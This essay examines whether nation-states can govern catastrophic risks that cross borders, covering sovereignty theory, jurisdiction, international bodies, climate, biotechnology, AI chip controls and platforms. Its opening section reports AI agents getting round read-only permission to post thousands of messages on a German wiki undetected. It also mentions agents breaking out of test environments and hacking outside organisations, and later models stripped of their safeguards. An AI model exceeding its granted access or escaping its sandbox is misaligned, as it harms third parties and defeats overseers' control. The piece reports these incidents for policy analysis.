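# Nation-state sovereignty and the governance of catastrophic technology risks that cross borders

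## Sovereignty, jurisdiction and the bodies above the state

About two hundred states divide most of the world's land, and each makes and enforces law within its own territory. Many are nation-states, whose citizens largely regard themselves as one people. Sovereignty is a state's claim to final legal authority within its territory and to freedom from outside authority. But greenhouse gases, engineered organisms, AI systems and digital platforms can harm countries whose governments had no say in their production or use. Scholars and officials disagree about whether sovereign states can govern the gravest of these risks, separately or by treaty, or whether some authority must pass to bodies above them.

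A small case shows most of the difficulty. In May 2026, thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) belonging to the US company OpenAI accessed a wiki where German software developers share notes. The agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that they got round the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to gather tips for their task. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a lower count of more than 15,000 edits over May and June, which went undetected until late August. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the site to coordinate (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*).

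The vandalism of the wiki was a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, but it is hard to say who was responsible for dealing with it. The developer answers to American law, while the site and its users are German. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), began looking into the matter, but its powers to enforce the EU's AI Act started only on 2 August, after the burst of edits in May and June. By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic over two other incidents, in which agents broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that lawyers doubt the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *EU’s AI rules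 face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) had raised the same doubt in October.

### Four senses of sovereignty

Whether Germany lost sovereignty when the agents arrived depends on what the word means. The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes four senses in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001).

- Domestic sovereignty is the structure of authority inside a state, together with its ability to regulate what people there do.
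- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the state's borders, whether goods, money, people, ideas or diseases.
- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent entity that can make treaties.
- Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authorities from the state's territory, in law and in fact. (Krasner's 2001 essay renames it "Vattelian", for reasons that come up below.)

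On this scheme the German case is fairly clear. Every other government still recognised Germany, no foreign official claimed to rule any part of it, and its courts worked as before, but it failed to control what came in. Krasner's own example is more extreme. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders at all, yet it could remain free from outside authority as long as no foreign power tried to reshape its government. People who argue that technology is eroding sovereignty usually mean this kind of loss of control, but they often go on to claim a loss of authority, which is different.

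A state can trade one kind of sovereignty for the other. EU members used their legal sovereignty, the capacity to sign treaties, to create a court and a monetary authority above them, and so chose to give up part of their Westphalian sovereignty. Krasner calls such a bargain a contract when each ruler's concession depends on the others keeping their side, and uses "convention" for promises that do not depend on what others do, such as human rights accords. An agreement to restrain a dangerous technology would nearly always be a contract, because a country that holds back its own laboratories gains little safety if everyone else carries on.

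The term "Westphalian" comes from the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties of Münster and Osnabrück that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Historians have good reason to doubt the many accounts that date the system of sovereign states from that peace. The treaties do not mention state sovereignty as a principle (Oxford University Press blog, 2014). According to Duck of Minerva's *The Myth of Westphalia*, the peace reduced the control over religion that German princes had held since 1555 and made France and Sweden guarantors of the Holy Roman Empire's constitution. This gave two foreign crowns a standing in German internal affairs, which is close to the opposite of the textbook account.

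Krasner traces the rule against interference to Christian Wolff and Emmerich de Vattel, legal theorists of the later eighteenth century, hence the term "Vattelian". Latin American states championed the rule in the nineteenth century because they were weak, and the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s. *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (Osiander 2001) argues that scholars who debate the end of the Westphalian system are comparing the present with a "largely imaginary" past. Proposals to share authority therefore break with a practice that is less settled than their opponents sometimes suppose. This history can't show whether sharing authority would make anyone safer.

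### Making rules, judging cases and enforcing decisions

Jurisdiction is the legal power through which a state acts on its claim to authority, and it has three parts. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes their definitions from the Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of foreign relations law published in 2018. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law through courts or tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to obey it.

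Lawyers distinguish between kinds of jurisdiction because international law limits each differently. The limits on enforcement are the strictest. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927) that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without a rule permitting it. Turkey had prosecuted a French officer after a collision at sea, and the court accepted that a state may, on its own territory, judge acts that took place elsewhere. How far international law restricts judging is still in dispute. According to the Restatement, custom imposes no limit on it, but Ryngaert thinks that it at least potentially does. Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) adds that states often hold back further than the law requires out of courtesy, which creates no obligation.

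A state can make rules that apply abroad because passing a rule does not require sending anyone there. The state needs a genuine connection to whatever it wants to regulate, usually through territory or nationality. The effects doctrine extends the territorial connection to conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. The classic statement of the doctrine is in the American judgment *Alcoa* (1945), a case about a foreign aluminium cartel. Judge Learned Hand called it settled law that a state may impose liability, even on people who owe it no allegiance, for acts abroad whose domestic consequences it condemns. *Extraterritoriality under competition law* notes that criminal courts had reasoned this way earlier. The Restatement now includes the doctrine in section 409, which H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States* reproduces.

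For technologies whose harm crosses borders, the effects doctrine is the main legal basis on which a state can act alone. Its weakness is that several states can invoke it over the same conduct. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), which Ryngaert discusses, the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to British reinsurers already regulated by British law. The majority saw no conflict between the two laws, but Justice Scalia objected that it had paid too little attention to Britain's interest. The 1987 Restatement had said that international law requires states to weigh each other's interests before applying their laws abroad. The 2018 version treats this only as a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert concedes that too few states follow the practice for it to count as customary law, but argues that broader principles such as non-intervention still support it. International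 law therefore has no agreed method for deciding which state should give way.

A state can pass laws that cover foreign companies, but it usually cannot enforce them abroad. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, places duties on online services available to British users, wherever the company is. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for failing to check users' ages. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in Washington, and in September a federal judge dismissed the suit because foreign governments and their agencies are generally immune from suit in American courts. According to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026), the judge did not decide whether anyone could collect the fines. 4chan has no physical presence in Britain, so Ofcom would probably need help from an American court,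 and American courts do not have to enforce foreign penalties.

Ofcom's overall record is similar. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, reported 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that sum. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the regulator's chief executive telling members of parliament that, if foreign courts obstruct it, Ofcom may have to accept that it cannot recover some of the money. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the quotation does not fully support the headline. The low figure is also due in good part to Ofcom's early focus on small services overseas. The largest technology companies, by contrast, have assets in Britain that a court can order bailiffs to seize.

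A regulator's power over a foreign company depends on whether the company has something to lose in the regulator's territory. Ofcom can also ask a British court to cut off a service's British income or block the site, which works because the order takes effect in Britain. The Commission has similar power over OpenAI because OpenAI wants European customers. A developer with no sales or assets in Europe would have little reason to reply to the Commission's letters. Even when a company pays a fine in full, the payment comes too late for the worst harms.

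### A scale of bodies above the state

States have created bodies to act together where no single state's authority reaches far enough, and these bodies differ greatly in their power to compel. Their rules may be hard law, which is legally binding, or soft law, which consists of agreed standards or promises without legal force. An intergovernmental body binds each state only to what that state has accepted, while a supranational body can make decisions that bind all its members, including those that voted against them.

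The table arranges five examples by formal power, from least to most. The G20 consists of nineteen large economies, the EU and the African Union. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are part of the United Nations (UN) system.

| Kind of body | Example | Who decides, and by what vote | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | G20 | Leaders and ministers, by consensus | Nobody, in law | Embarrassment at most |
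| Forum | UN General Assembly | All members, one vote each; two-thirds on important questions | Nobody, on most subjects | Criticism |
| Treaty with no enforcement | WHO's International Health Regulations | All WHO members, one vote each, by simple majority | Every member that does not opt out in time | Talks, or arbitration if both sides agree |
| Treaty body with inspectors | IAEA | A board of 35 states, mostly by simple majority | States that have signed an inspection agreement | A report to the UN Security Council; loss of the agency's technical help |
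| Supranational regulator | EU | For most laws, 55% of member states with 65% of the population, plus a majority in the European Parliament | All members, and companies directly | Court-ordered fines on states; fines on companies |

A majority of states can pass the WHO's rules, but a state that objects in time is not bound by them. The rules therefore still rest on consent rather than supranational authority, with silence counted as consent. The IAEA can do more because states consent once, in advance. After a country has agreed to inspections of its nuclear material, the agency's board can find it in breach over its protests. But the agency can punish a country only by withdrawing its own help, and it has to refer the matter to the Security Council.

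The UN does not fit at a single point on the scale because of the Security Council. The Council's decisions bind every UN member, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force, which is more than the EU can do. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. For most countries, the Council is a supranational body with military force behind it, but the five can block any measure against themselves. This is a serious gap for AI because the leading developers work in two of the five, the United States and China.

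A body's formal power is also a poor guide to how much it changes behaviour. Ofcom's rules are legally binding and backed by fines, but most of the companies it fined have not paid. A government may keep a promise that has no legal force because breaking it would do the government more harm than keeping it.

### Catastrophic risk and three ways to govern it

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm that would kill or ruin large numbers of people across many countries. The literature on global catastrophic risk often uses a narrower definition. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) describes the subject of that literature as hazards that are ruinous or terminal for all of humanity. Some of the economists it reviews treat the danger as an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity causing it. For example, a laboratory that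 publishes a method for making a dangerous pathogen gets credit for the discovery, while people in every country bear the risk.

Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in the British government, the US Congress, the UN, the European Commission, companies and civil society. Many were sceptical of existing arrangements, and several thought governments would improve them only after a disaster. A UN official working on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The sample is too small to represent officials in general, and the researchers recruited it largely through their own contacts. The interviews also took place before the EU had an AI law. They are still decent evidence that some of the people who run the current system have doubts about it.

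Proposals for doing better fall into three broad groups. The first would leave authority with states, each regulating at home and using access to its market to influence companies abroad, much as Ofcom and the Commission are trying to do. The second would have states agree to limits on condition that the others accept them too, with or without inspectors. Nathan and Hyams review a proposal to use existing international law for a collective commitment of this kind. The third and most ambitious would give a body above the state the power to overrule a government that disagrees. Such a body could resemble the EU's institutions but cover a single technology. In the most extreme version, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that unknown dangers from new technology give a strong reason for a world government with unprecedented surveillance of individuals. The objection that democracy depends on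 the nation-state has most force against this version.

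## How climate, biotechnology, AI and platform risks cross borders

A government's options against a danger from abroad depend on how the danger travels. No government can stop greenhouse gases at its border, but it has some leverage over a foreign social media company that needs users, advertisers and often an office in the country. An arrangement that works for platforms may therefore do nothing about greenhouse gases, and the case for authority above the state may be strong for some technologies and weak for others.

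### Climate change

Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, and a large part of it stays there for centuries. Temperature therefore depends more on total emissions to date than on any single year's emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated in 2021 that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. At recent rates, the world emits that much in roughly 25 years.

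A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage in Bangladesh whether it was emitted in Texas or Shanxi. Governments, companies and households in a few large economies make most of the decisions that determine global emissions. China emits about 30% of the world's carbon dioxide each year, and the United States has emitted the most since industrialisation began, about a quarter of the cumulative total. The losses fall everywhere, but most heavily on people in hot, poor or low-lying countries, who have no say in American or Chinese policy.

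A government might knowingly do too little to prevent harm that falls mostly on other countries. Suppose a state's emissions cause $100 of harm worldwide, and 2% of that harm falls on its own residents. Preventing the harm saves the state $2, so it will pay at most $2 to do so. It would reject a measure costing $30, even though the world as a whole would see a net gain of $70.

The calculation assumes that the government counts only its own residents' losses, and that nobody abroad pays it to do more or punishes it for doing less. It also leaves out side benefits, such as the cleaner local air that comes from closing a coal plant. These benefits can justify a good deal of climate policy on selfish grounds.

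US agencies have made a similar calculation in practice. The first Trump administration had them value a tonne of carbon dioxide by the damage it does inside the United States rather than worldwide. *Social Cost of Carbon* (US Government Accountability Office, 2020) found that the new values were about seven times lower than the old ones. On those figures, the United States would pay about $14 to prevent $100 of harm. That is more than $2 because the United States is a large country, but it still leaves out most of the harm.

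Suppose there are fifty states like the one in the example, each causing $100 of harm and bearing 2% of the total. If every state spends $30 to prevent the harm it causes, each avoids $100 of losses and ends up $70 better off. If only one state does, it ends up $28 worse off. An agreement that they will all spend the money is the kind of bargain Krasner calls a contract, and the climate treaties are attempts to reach one.

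A state has full legal authority over its own power stations, vehicle standards and forests, and it can build sea walls, but it has very little control over its climate. Britain emits less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide, so even a perfectly enforced national ban on fossil fuels would barely change its climate.

### Biotechnology

An engineered organism can cross a border inside a traveller, an animal or a shipment, and the means of making one can cross as DNA in the post or as a published method. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, reproduce a World Health Organization scale of biological risks that runs from natural outbreaks through accidents to deliberate misuse. They add well-meant releases with unforeseen effects. Except in natural outbreaks, the decision-maker may be a laboratory head, a funder or a company filling an order, working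 under one country's law, while the people at risk may live anywhere.

Research has probably caused an international outbreak before. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from about 1950, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Several companies make DNA to customers' designs and ship it abroad. Many check orders for dangerous sequences, mostly voluntarily. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024), in *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, tested these checks by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 of which sent them. A country that forces its own suppliers to screen properly gains some safety, but not much if a malicious customer can order from a supplier in another country.

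This makes biotechnology a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. Most of the climate problem would be solved if nine-tenths of the world's emitters cut their emissions to zero, but even if nine-tenths of the world's laboratories became perfectly safe, a pandemic could still start in one of the rest. Careless laboratories are also hard to find, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections, as Rhodes and Kemp point out.

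Mirror life is a more speculative danger, and for now an easier one to control. A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, such as "right-handed" amino acids in place of the "left-handed" ones in natural proteins. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024), 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread through many ecosystems. They argued that nobody should create one unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. They thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away and would take a large investment. A fairly small number of funders and governments could therefore stop the work now, before the techniques become cheap.

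At home, a state can stockpile vaccines, license laboratories, attach safety conditions to research funding and require DNA suppliers to screen orders. Border controls can also delay the spread of a disease. New Zealand kept COVID-19 from spreading widely until early 2022, when most adults had already been vaccinated. But New Zealand is a remote group of islands, and few countries could do the same.

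### How many states can cause a disaster

The risk of a disaster depends heavily on how many states are able to cause one. Suppose that each of 190 states has a 0.1% chance each year of a grave failure, such as the escape of an engineered pathogen, and that one failure is enough to harm everyone. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 190 states avoid one is 0.999^190, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 17% a year. If only five states have the technology, the chance is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5% a year.

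Changing the assumptions gives a better feel for what drives the result:

| States that can cause a disaster | Yearly chance in each | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 95, because the other half have removed the risk | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10 careless states, the other 180 having removed the risk | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5, cutting corners to beat one another | 4% | 18% |

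The 0.1% figure is invented, and real failures are not independent. States that copy the same faulty safety procedure would tend to fail together. This lowers the chance of any failure in a given year but raises the chance of several at once. Still, the contrast between 190 states and five does not depend much on the exact figure, as long as it is small.

Concentration makes national control more workable, because five competent governments can supervise the laboratories on their own territory without persuading 185 others to do the same. But competition can cancel this benefit. In the last row of the table, five states that each run a 4% risk are together as dangerous as 190 careful ones. National control also leaves people in the other 185 countries dependent on governments they did not elect and can't remove.

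### AI: copies, remote access and agents

AI crosses borders in three ways, which leave governments with very different amounts of control. Most leading American AI companies keep their models on their own or rented computers and sell access over the internet. A model may run in Virginia and answer questions from users in Nairobi, but the company can cut off a user, and its government can order it to do so. Agents can also act on foreign websites and computers, as OpenAI's did on the German wiki. Governments can hold a company to account for these agents too, at least when someone can trace them.

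Open-weight models are harder to control. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, explain that nobody can recall weights after a public release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but determined users can keep or share their own and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of text models altered specifically to disable safeguards. It adds that such models often pass between many people in several jurisdictions, and that no one can monitor their use centrally. A government that wants to stop a misuse may therefore have no company it can order to act.

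For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. However, *Beyond the Binary* (2025) compared the European Union, the United States, China, Britain and international forums, and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly.

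Relatively few people decide which AI models the world gets. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, American developers produced 64.5% of notable models in 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2%. These models can cause harm anywhere people use them. Because a few models underlie many products, one flaw can also spread to hospitals, banks and schools in many countries at once.

Bengio and colleagues describe arguments for and against international coordination. Without it, companies can move to avoid strict rules, and countries with weak regulators may be unable to protect their citizens. But coordination constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room to try out different rules and can involve long negotiations between governments with different values. Their report does not recommend a policy and leaves open the hardest question, which is where coordination is needed. That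 is a reasonable position for a document written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

AI can also make biological risks worse. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If open-weight models become as capable and users strip out the safeguards, more people in more countries could cause a biological disaster. In the calculation above, the number of possible sources of failure would rise from about five towards 190.

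States can take some measures on AI without anyone's permission, such as setting rules for the hospitals, banks and ministries that use it, strengthening their computer networks and deciding what AI agents may do on them. However, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that only about a third of the countries it assessed have fairly stable arrangements for what agents may do, who is responsible for them and how to trace their actions.

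### Chips and data centres

Computing power is the easiest part of AI for a state to control. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that are hard to hide because they can use as much electricity as a city. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, TSMC makes them mainly in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. The number of states that must cooperate to control the supply is therefore much closer to five than to 190.

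The United States has used this position to limit China's access to advanced chips, though its policy has not been steady. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, such as Nvidia's H200. It began to judge applications case by case, under strict conditions.

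Chinese companies also had ways to use chips outside China. Quartz (2026) described concerns that some had obtained Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. On 31 May, BIS (2026) issued guidance that the licence requirement depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered, not where the chips are delivered. The guidance did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had.

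Chinese laboratories could still use chips remotely by renting time on them in another country, without owning or importing them. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

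This extraterritorial rule is more likely to be enforced than Ofcom's fines on 4chan, because a data centre in Malaysia that ignores it risks losing its supply of new chips, which it can't easily replace. The rule increases American control over the technology, but it also reduces other countries' control over their own data centres. A Malaysian company may need Washington's permission to serve a Chinese customer on Malaysian soil, whatever Malaysia's government thinks.

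Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows the limits of such controls. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates the public release of its weights to 4 November and ranks it first among open-weight models a month later. The American rule came fifteen days after the release, so it could not recall copies already downloaded. People outside China with suitable hardware can run the model without renting anything from a company the rule covers.

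The rule could do more about Moonshot's next model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. This evidence is thin, and the sources may have an interest in the outcome. If the estimate is about right, chip controls can delay a dangerous capability by months or perhaps a few years, but they can't contain one after release.

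The developer's decisions before release matter more for a model like this. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues describe evidence that this kind of filtering can resist later tampering about ten times more effectively than defences added after training. The precaution was probably worthwhile but modest, since the model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot made this decision in China, but it affects every country with vulnerable computers.

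Control over chips may also weaken over time. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, which makes legal thresholds based on training less useful. Researchers are also experimenting with spreading training across many sites. Both developments would make it harder for governments to find the few data centres they need to monitor. National control of computing power therefore looks workable today, mainly for the United States and its close supply-chain partners, but it would be risky to assume this will last.

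### What experts think of the odds

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few attempts to quantify the failure of AI governance. It surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

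The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Harm counted as "catastrophic" if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. "Governance failure" meant regulation and oversight that do not keep up with AI, and 155 experts claimed expertise in it.

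If governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at about 14% from governance failure and 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) from competitive races between developers or states. In a second scenario, with practical and cost-effective precautions, the figure for races fell to 7%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

These numbers are probably too high as forecasts of what people ordinarily call a disaster. The experts were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a track record, many had volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The threshold is also fairly low, whereas Rhodes and Kemp count a risk as globally catastrophic only if it could kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths gave chances of only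 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The figures for different risks also cannot be added together, because much of the harm from bad governance comes from failing to prevent other dangers.

The study's findings about responsibility are more useful for judging whether states can cope. The panel judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments to be the most responsible for dealing with the risks. As with emissions, the people who can act are mostly not the ones who would suffer. Saeri and colleagues observe that most current legislation applies within countries, not across them, and that risks such as cyberattacks and AI races may need international coordination. They did not ask the panel whether such coordination would succeed.

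### Who pays when AI causes harm abroad

One way to correct an externality is to make those who cause the harm pay for it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains why this is difficult when the harm crosses a border. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised the questions of whose courts should hear such a case and whose law they should apply. These questions arose even though the case was about as simple as a cross-border AI case can be, with one victim, one company and one false statement.

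Most cases would involve more companies. Tran gives the example of a business in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the American company Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the victim has a fairly clear claim against the local business, but it is unsettled whether Meta owes anything. The local business may be too small to pay, while Meta, which has the money, is in another jurisdiction and may never have heard of the chatbot.

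The rules for nuclear accidents are a possible model. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a reactor is liable for an accident whether or not it was at fault, so victims do not have to work out which of many suppliers made the mistake. They bring their claims in the country where the accident happened. The operator's insurance must provide at least €700 million in compensation, the state at least another €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million more.

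Tran doubts that states could easily copy this for AI. A reactor has one wealthy operator, whereas an AI product may involve a model developer, several companies that modified the model, and a small business that sells it. Victims would go unpaid if the small business were liable, but making the original developer liable for every later use could discourage open release altogether, though some people would welcome that. Countries with little AI industry may also object to paying into a fund for risks that American and Chinese companies create.

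The three layers of nuclear cover add up to at least €1.5 billion, while the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophic financial loss is more than fifty times as high. Liability also gives a company that would go bankrupt at $10 billion no further financial reason to prevent a loss of $100 billion. An international liability scheme could help people in the mayor's position a great deal, and it might encourage insurers to demand better safety practices. For the gravest risks, though, it could only supplement rules that prevent the harm.

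### Digital platforms

Platforms such as social networks and video sites carry posts, advertisements and personal data across borders. A company usually designs its service and sets the rules under the law of one country, most often the United States, then offers the service nearly everywhere. Its engineers may change what hundreds of millions of people see while knowing little about their countries. The service can also harm people who have never used it.

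The worst well-documented case is Myanmar. Soldiers and nationalists used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority before and during the army's 2017 campaign, which killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. UN investigators found in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to those spreading hate and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. It is hard to say how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook, since the army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades.

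Even this does not quite fit the definition of a catastrophic risk, because the deaths and expulsions were concentrated in one country. Platform harms would count if the same thing happened in many countries at once, or if platforms made another catastrophe much worse, for example by spreading false claims that led people to refuse a vaccine in a severe pandemic. Fraud, bullying, defamation and compulsive use do not count, though they affect far more people. Governments have good reasons to regulate them that do not depend on any danger to the world as a whole. Saeri and colleagues' wider definition, which includes a worldwide loss of trust in facts, would cover more platform harms, but people would keep disagreeing about whether such a catastrophe had already happened.

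States have more power over the risks from large platforms than over the other three, because a platform needs continuing access to its users. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X, formerly Twitter, after the company defied orders to suspend accounts and failed to name a legal representative in the country. X complied and paid its fines, and the service returned in October. The European Union's Digital Services Act also relies on platforms' need for access to users, and the EU market is much larger than Brazil's.

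This power has limits even against companies that want to stay. Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay news publishers, and Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there, judging that the publishers would lose more than it would.

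## The case for leaving authority with nation-states

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the American law professor Craig Lerner (2018) accepts that dangerous technologies cross borders but argues at length that national governments should keep the final say over them. He thinks humanity is still safer divided, and he takes his title from the Bible story in which people build a tower to heaven, partly for safety, and God stops them by dividing their common language.

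He considers all threats to civilisation, from asteroids to AI. He suspects that people call for global governance of global threats mostly because the word "global" appears in both. He expects national governments to cope better than an international body would, because they answer to voters, compete with one another and make their mistakes separately. He also fears that a body strong enough to overrule them all could itself become a threat.

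### Countries have different stakes

Lerner doubts that states would accept a global authority, because they face different dangers. Russia and Canada might gain farmland from modest warming. Germany covers about 0.07% of the Earth's surface, so it has little to fear from a direct hit by a smaller asteroid. A strike at sea, however, could send a tsunami into Indonesia or Japan. Some dangers, such as a nearby exploding star, would hit everyone, but nobody can prevent them. The countries that would gain the most from AI research have the least reason to give up control of it.

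Some details of Lerner's argument are weak. He suggests that people in the Siberian city of Yakutsk, where January averages −38°C, are unlikely to see warming as urgent, but Yakutsk stands on permafrost, and its buildings crack when the ground thaws. He also writes that AI experiments cost little and that small groups could run them unnoticed. This is true of stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model, but not of training a leading one. Still, he is right that stakes differ, and the slow progress of climate diplomacy suggests that these differences matter a great deal.

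But a global authority can be necessary even when states won't accept one, and the risk then goes ungoverned. Lerner describes a world in which 194 countries restrain their emissions or their AI research and one large country does not, and he grants that the efforts of the 194 might not be enough.

### Groupthink, experiments and redundancy

Lerner also worries that a single global institution would silence dissenters. Analysts tend to get ahead by telling their superiors what they want to hear. In 1983 a CIA analyst listed the weaknesses that would soon bring down the Soviet Union, but he was in a tiny minority. Almost nobody before September 2001 imagined terrorists using airliners as weapons. These failures occurred inside national agencies, so keeping authority with states does not prevent groupthink, and it helps only if different states make different mistakes.

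Countries are more likely to do so if they try different policies. Lerner compares them to the American states, which judges and scholars often describe as laboratories for testing laws. If one state's rule works, others can copy it, and if it fails, the damage stays local. Lerner concedes that the case for central control is clear when one jurisdiction's actions harm another. He also thinks a cure for an apocalyptic disease would most likely come from central government planning, which a national government could provide.

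Lerner also argues from redundancy. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of finding a solution, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. He believes that fifty people working in ten separate teams would do considerably better than the same fifty working together.

That depends on how much splitting them up lowers each team's chance of success. If each small team had only a 2% chance, the ten together would have about an 18% chance, and a single large team with a 25% chance would be more likely to succeed. A central authority can also fund parallel attempts. The Manhattan Project, which Lerner admires as a national effort, pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once, and plutonium as well.

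The search for COVID-19 vaccines fits his model well. Australia abandoned its leading candidate in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests, and the American company Merck dropped both of its candidates a month later. By then German, American and British teams had working vaccines, and the failures did little harm because one success was enough.

A single failure is enough to cause a leak, so the risk grows with the number of countries that have a dangerous laboratory. If ten countries each have a laboratory with a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen, the chance of at least one release is about 65%. Lerner gives the example of three independent systems that each have a 1% chance of failing. If any one of them is sufficient, all three fail together only once in a million times. This describes three layers of protection around one laboratory, such as a sealed room,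 air filters and vaccinated staff. Laboratories in three different countries don't protect against each other's leaks, so if each has a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one is about 3%.

Lerner's arguments therefore suit some problems much better than others:

| Problem | Do separate national efforts help? |
|---|---|
| Finding a vaccine or a cheaper source of clean energy | Yes. One success can serve everyone, if its owners share it |
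| Detecting asteroids | Yes. One capable country can do most of the work |
| Choosing rules for social media or for AI in hospitals | Mostly. Countries can compare results and repeal bad rules |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Partly. Each cut helps a little, but no country can make up for the rest |
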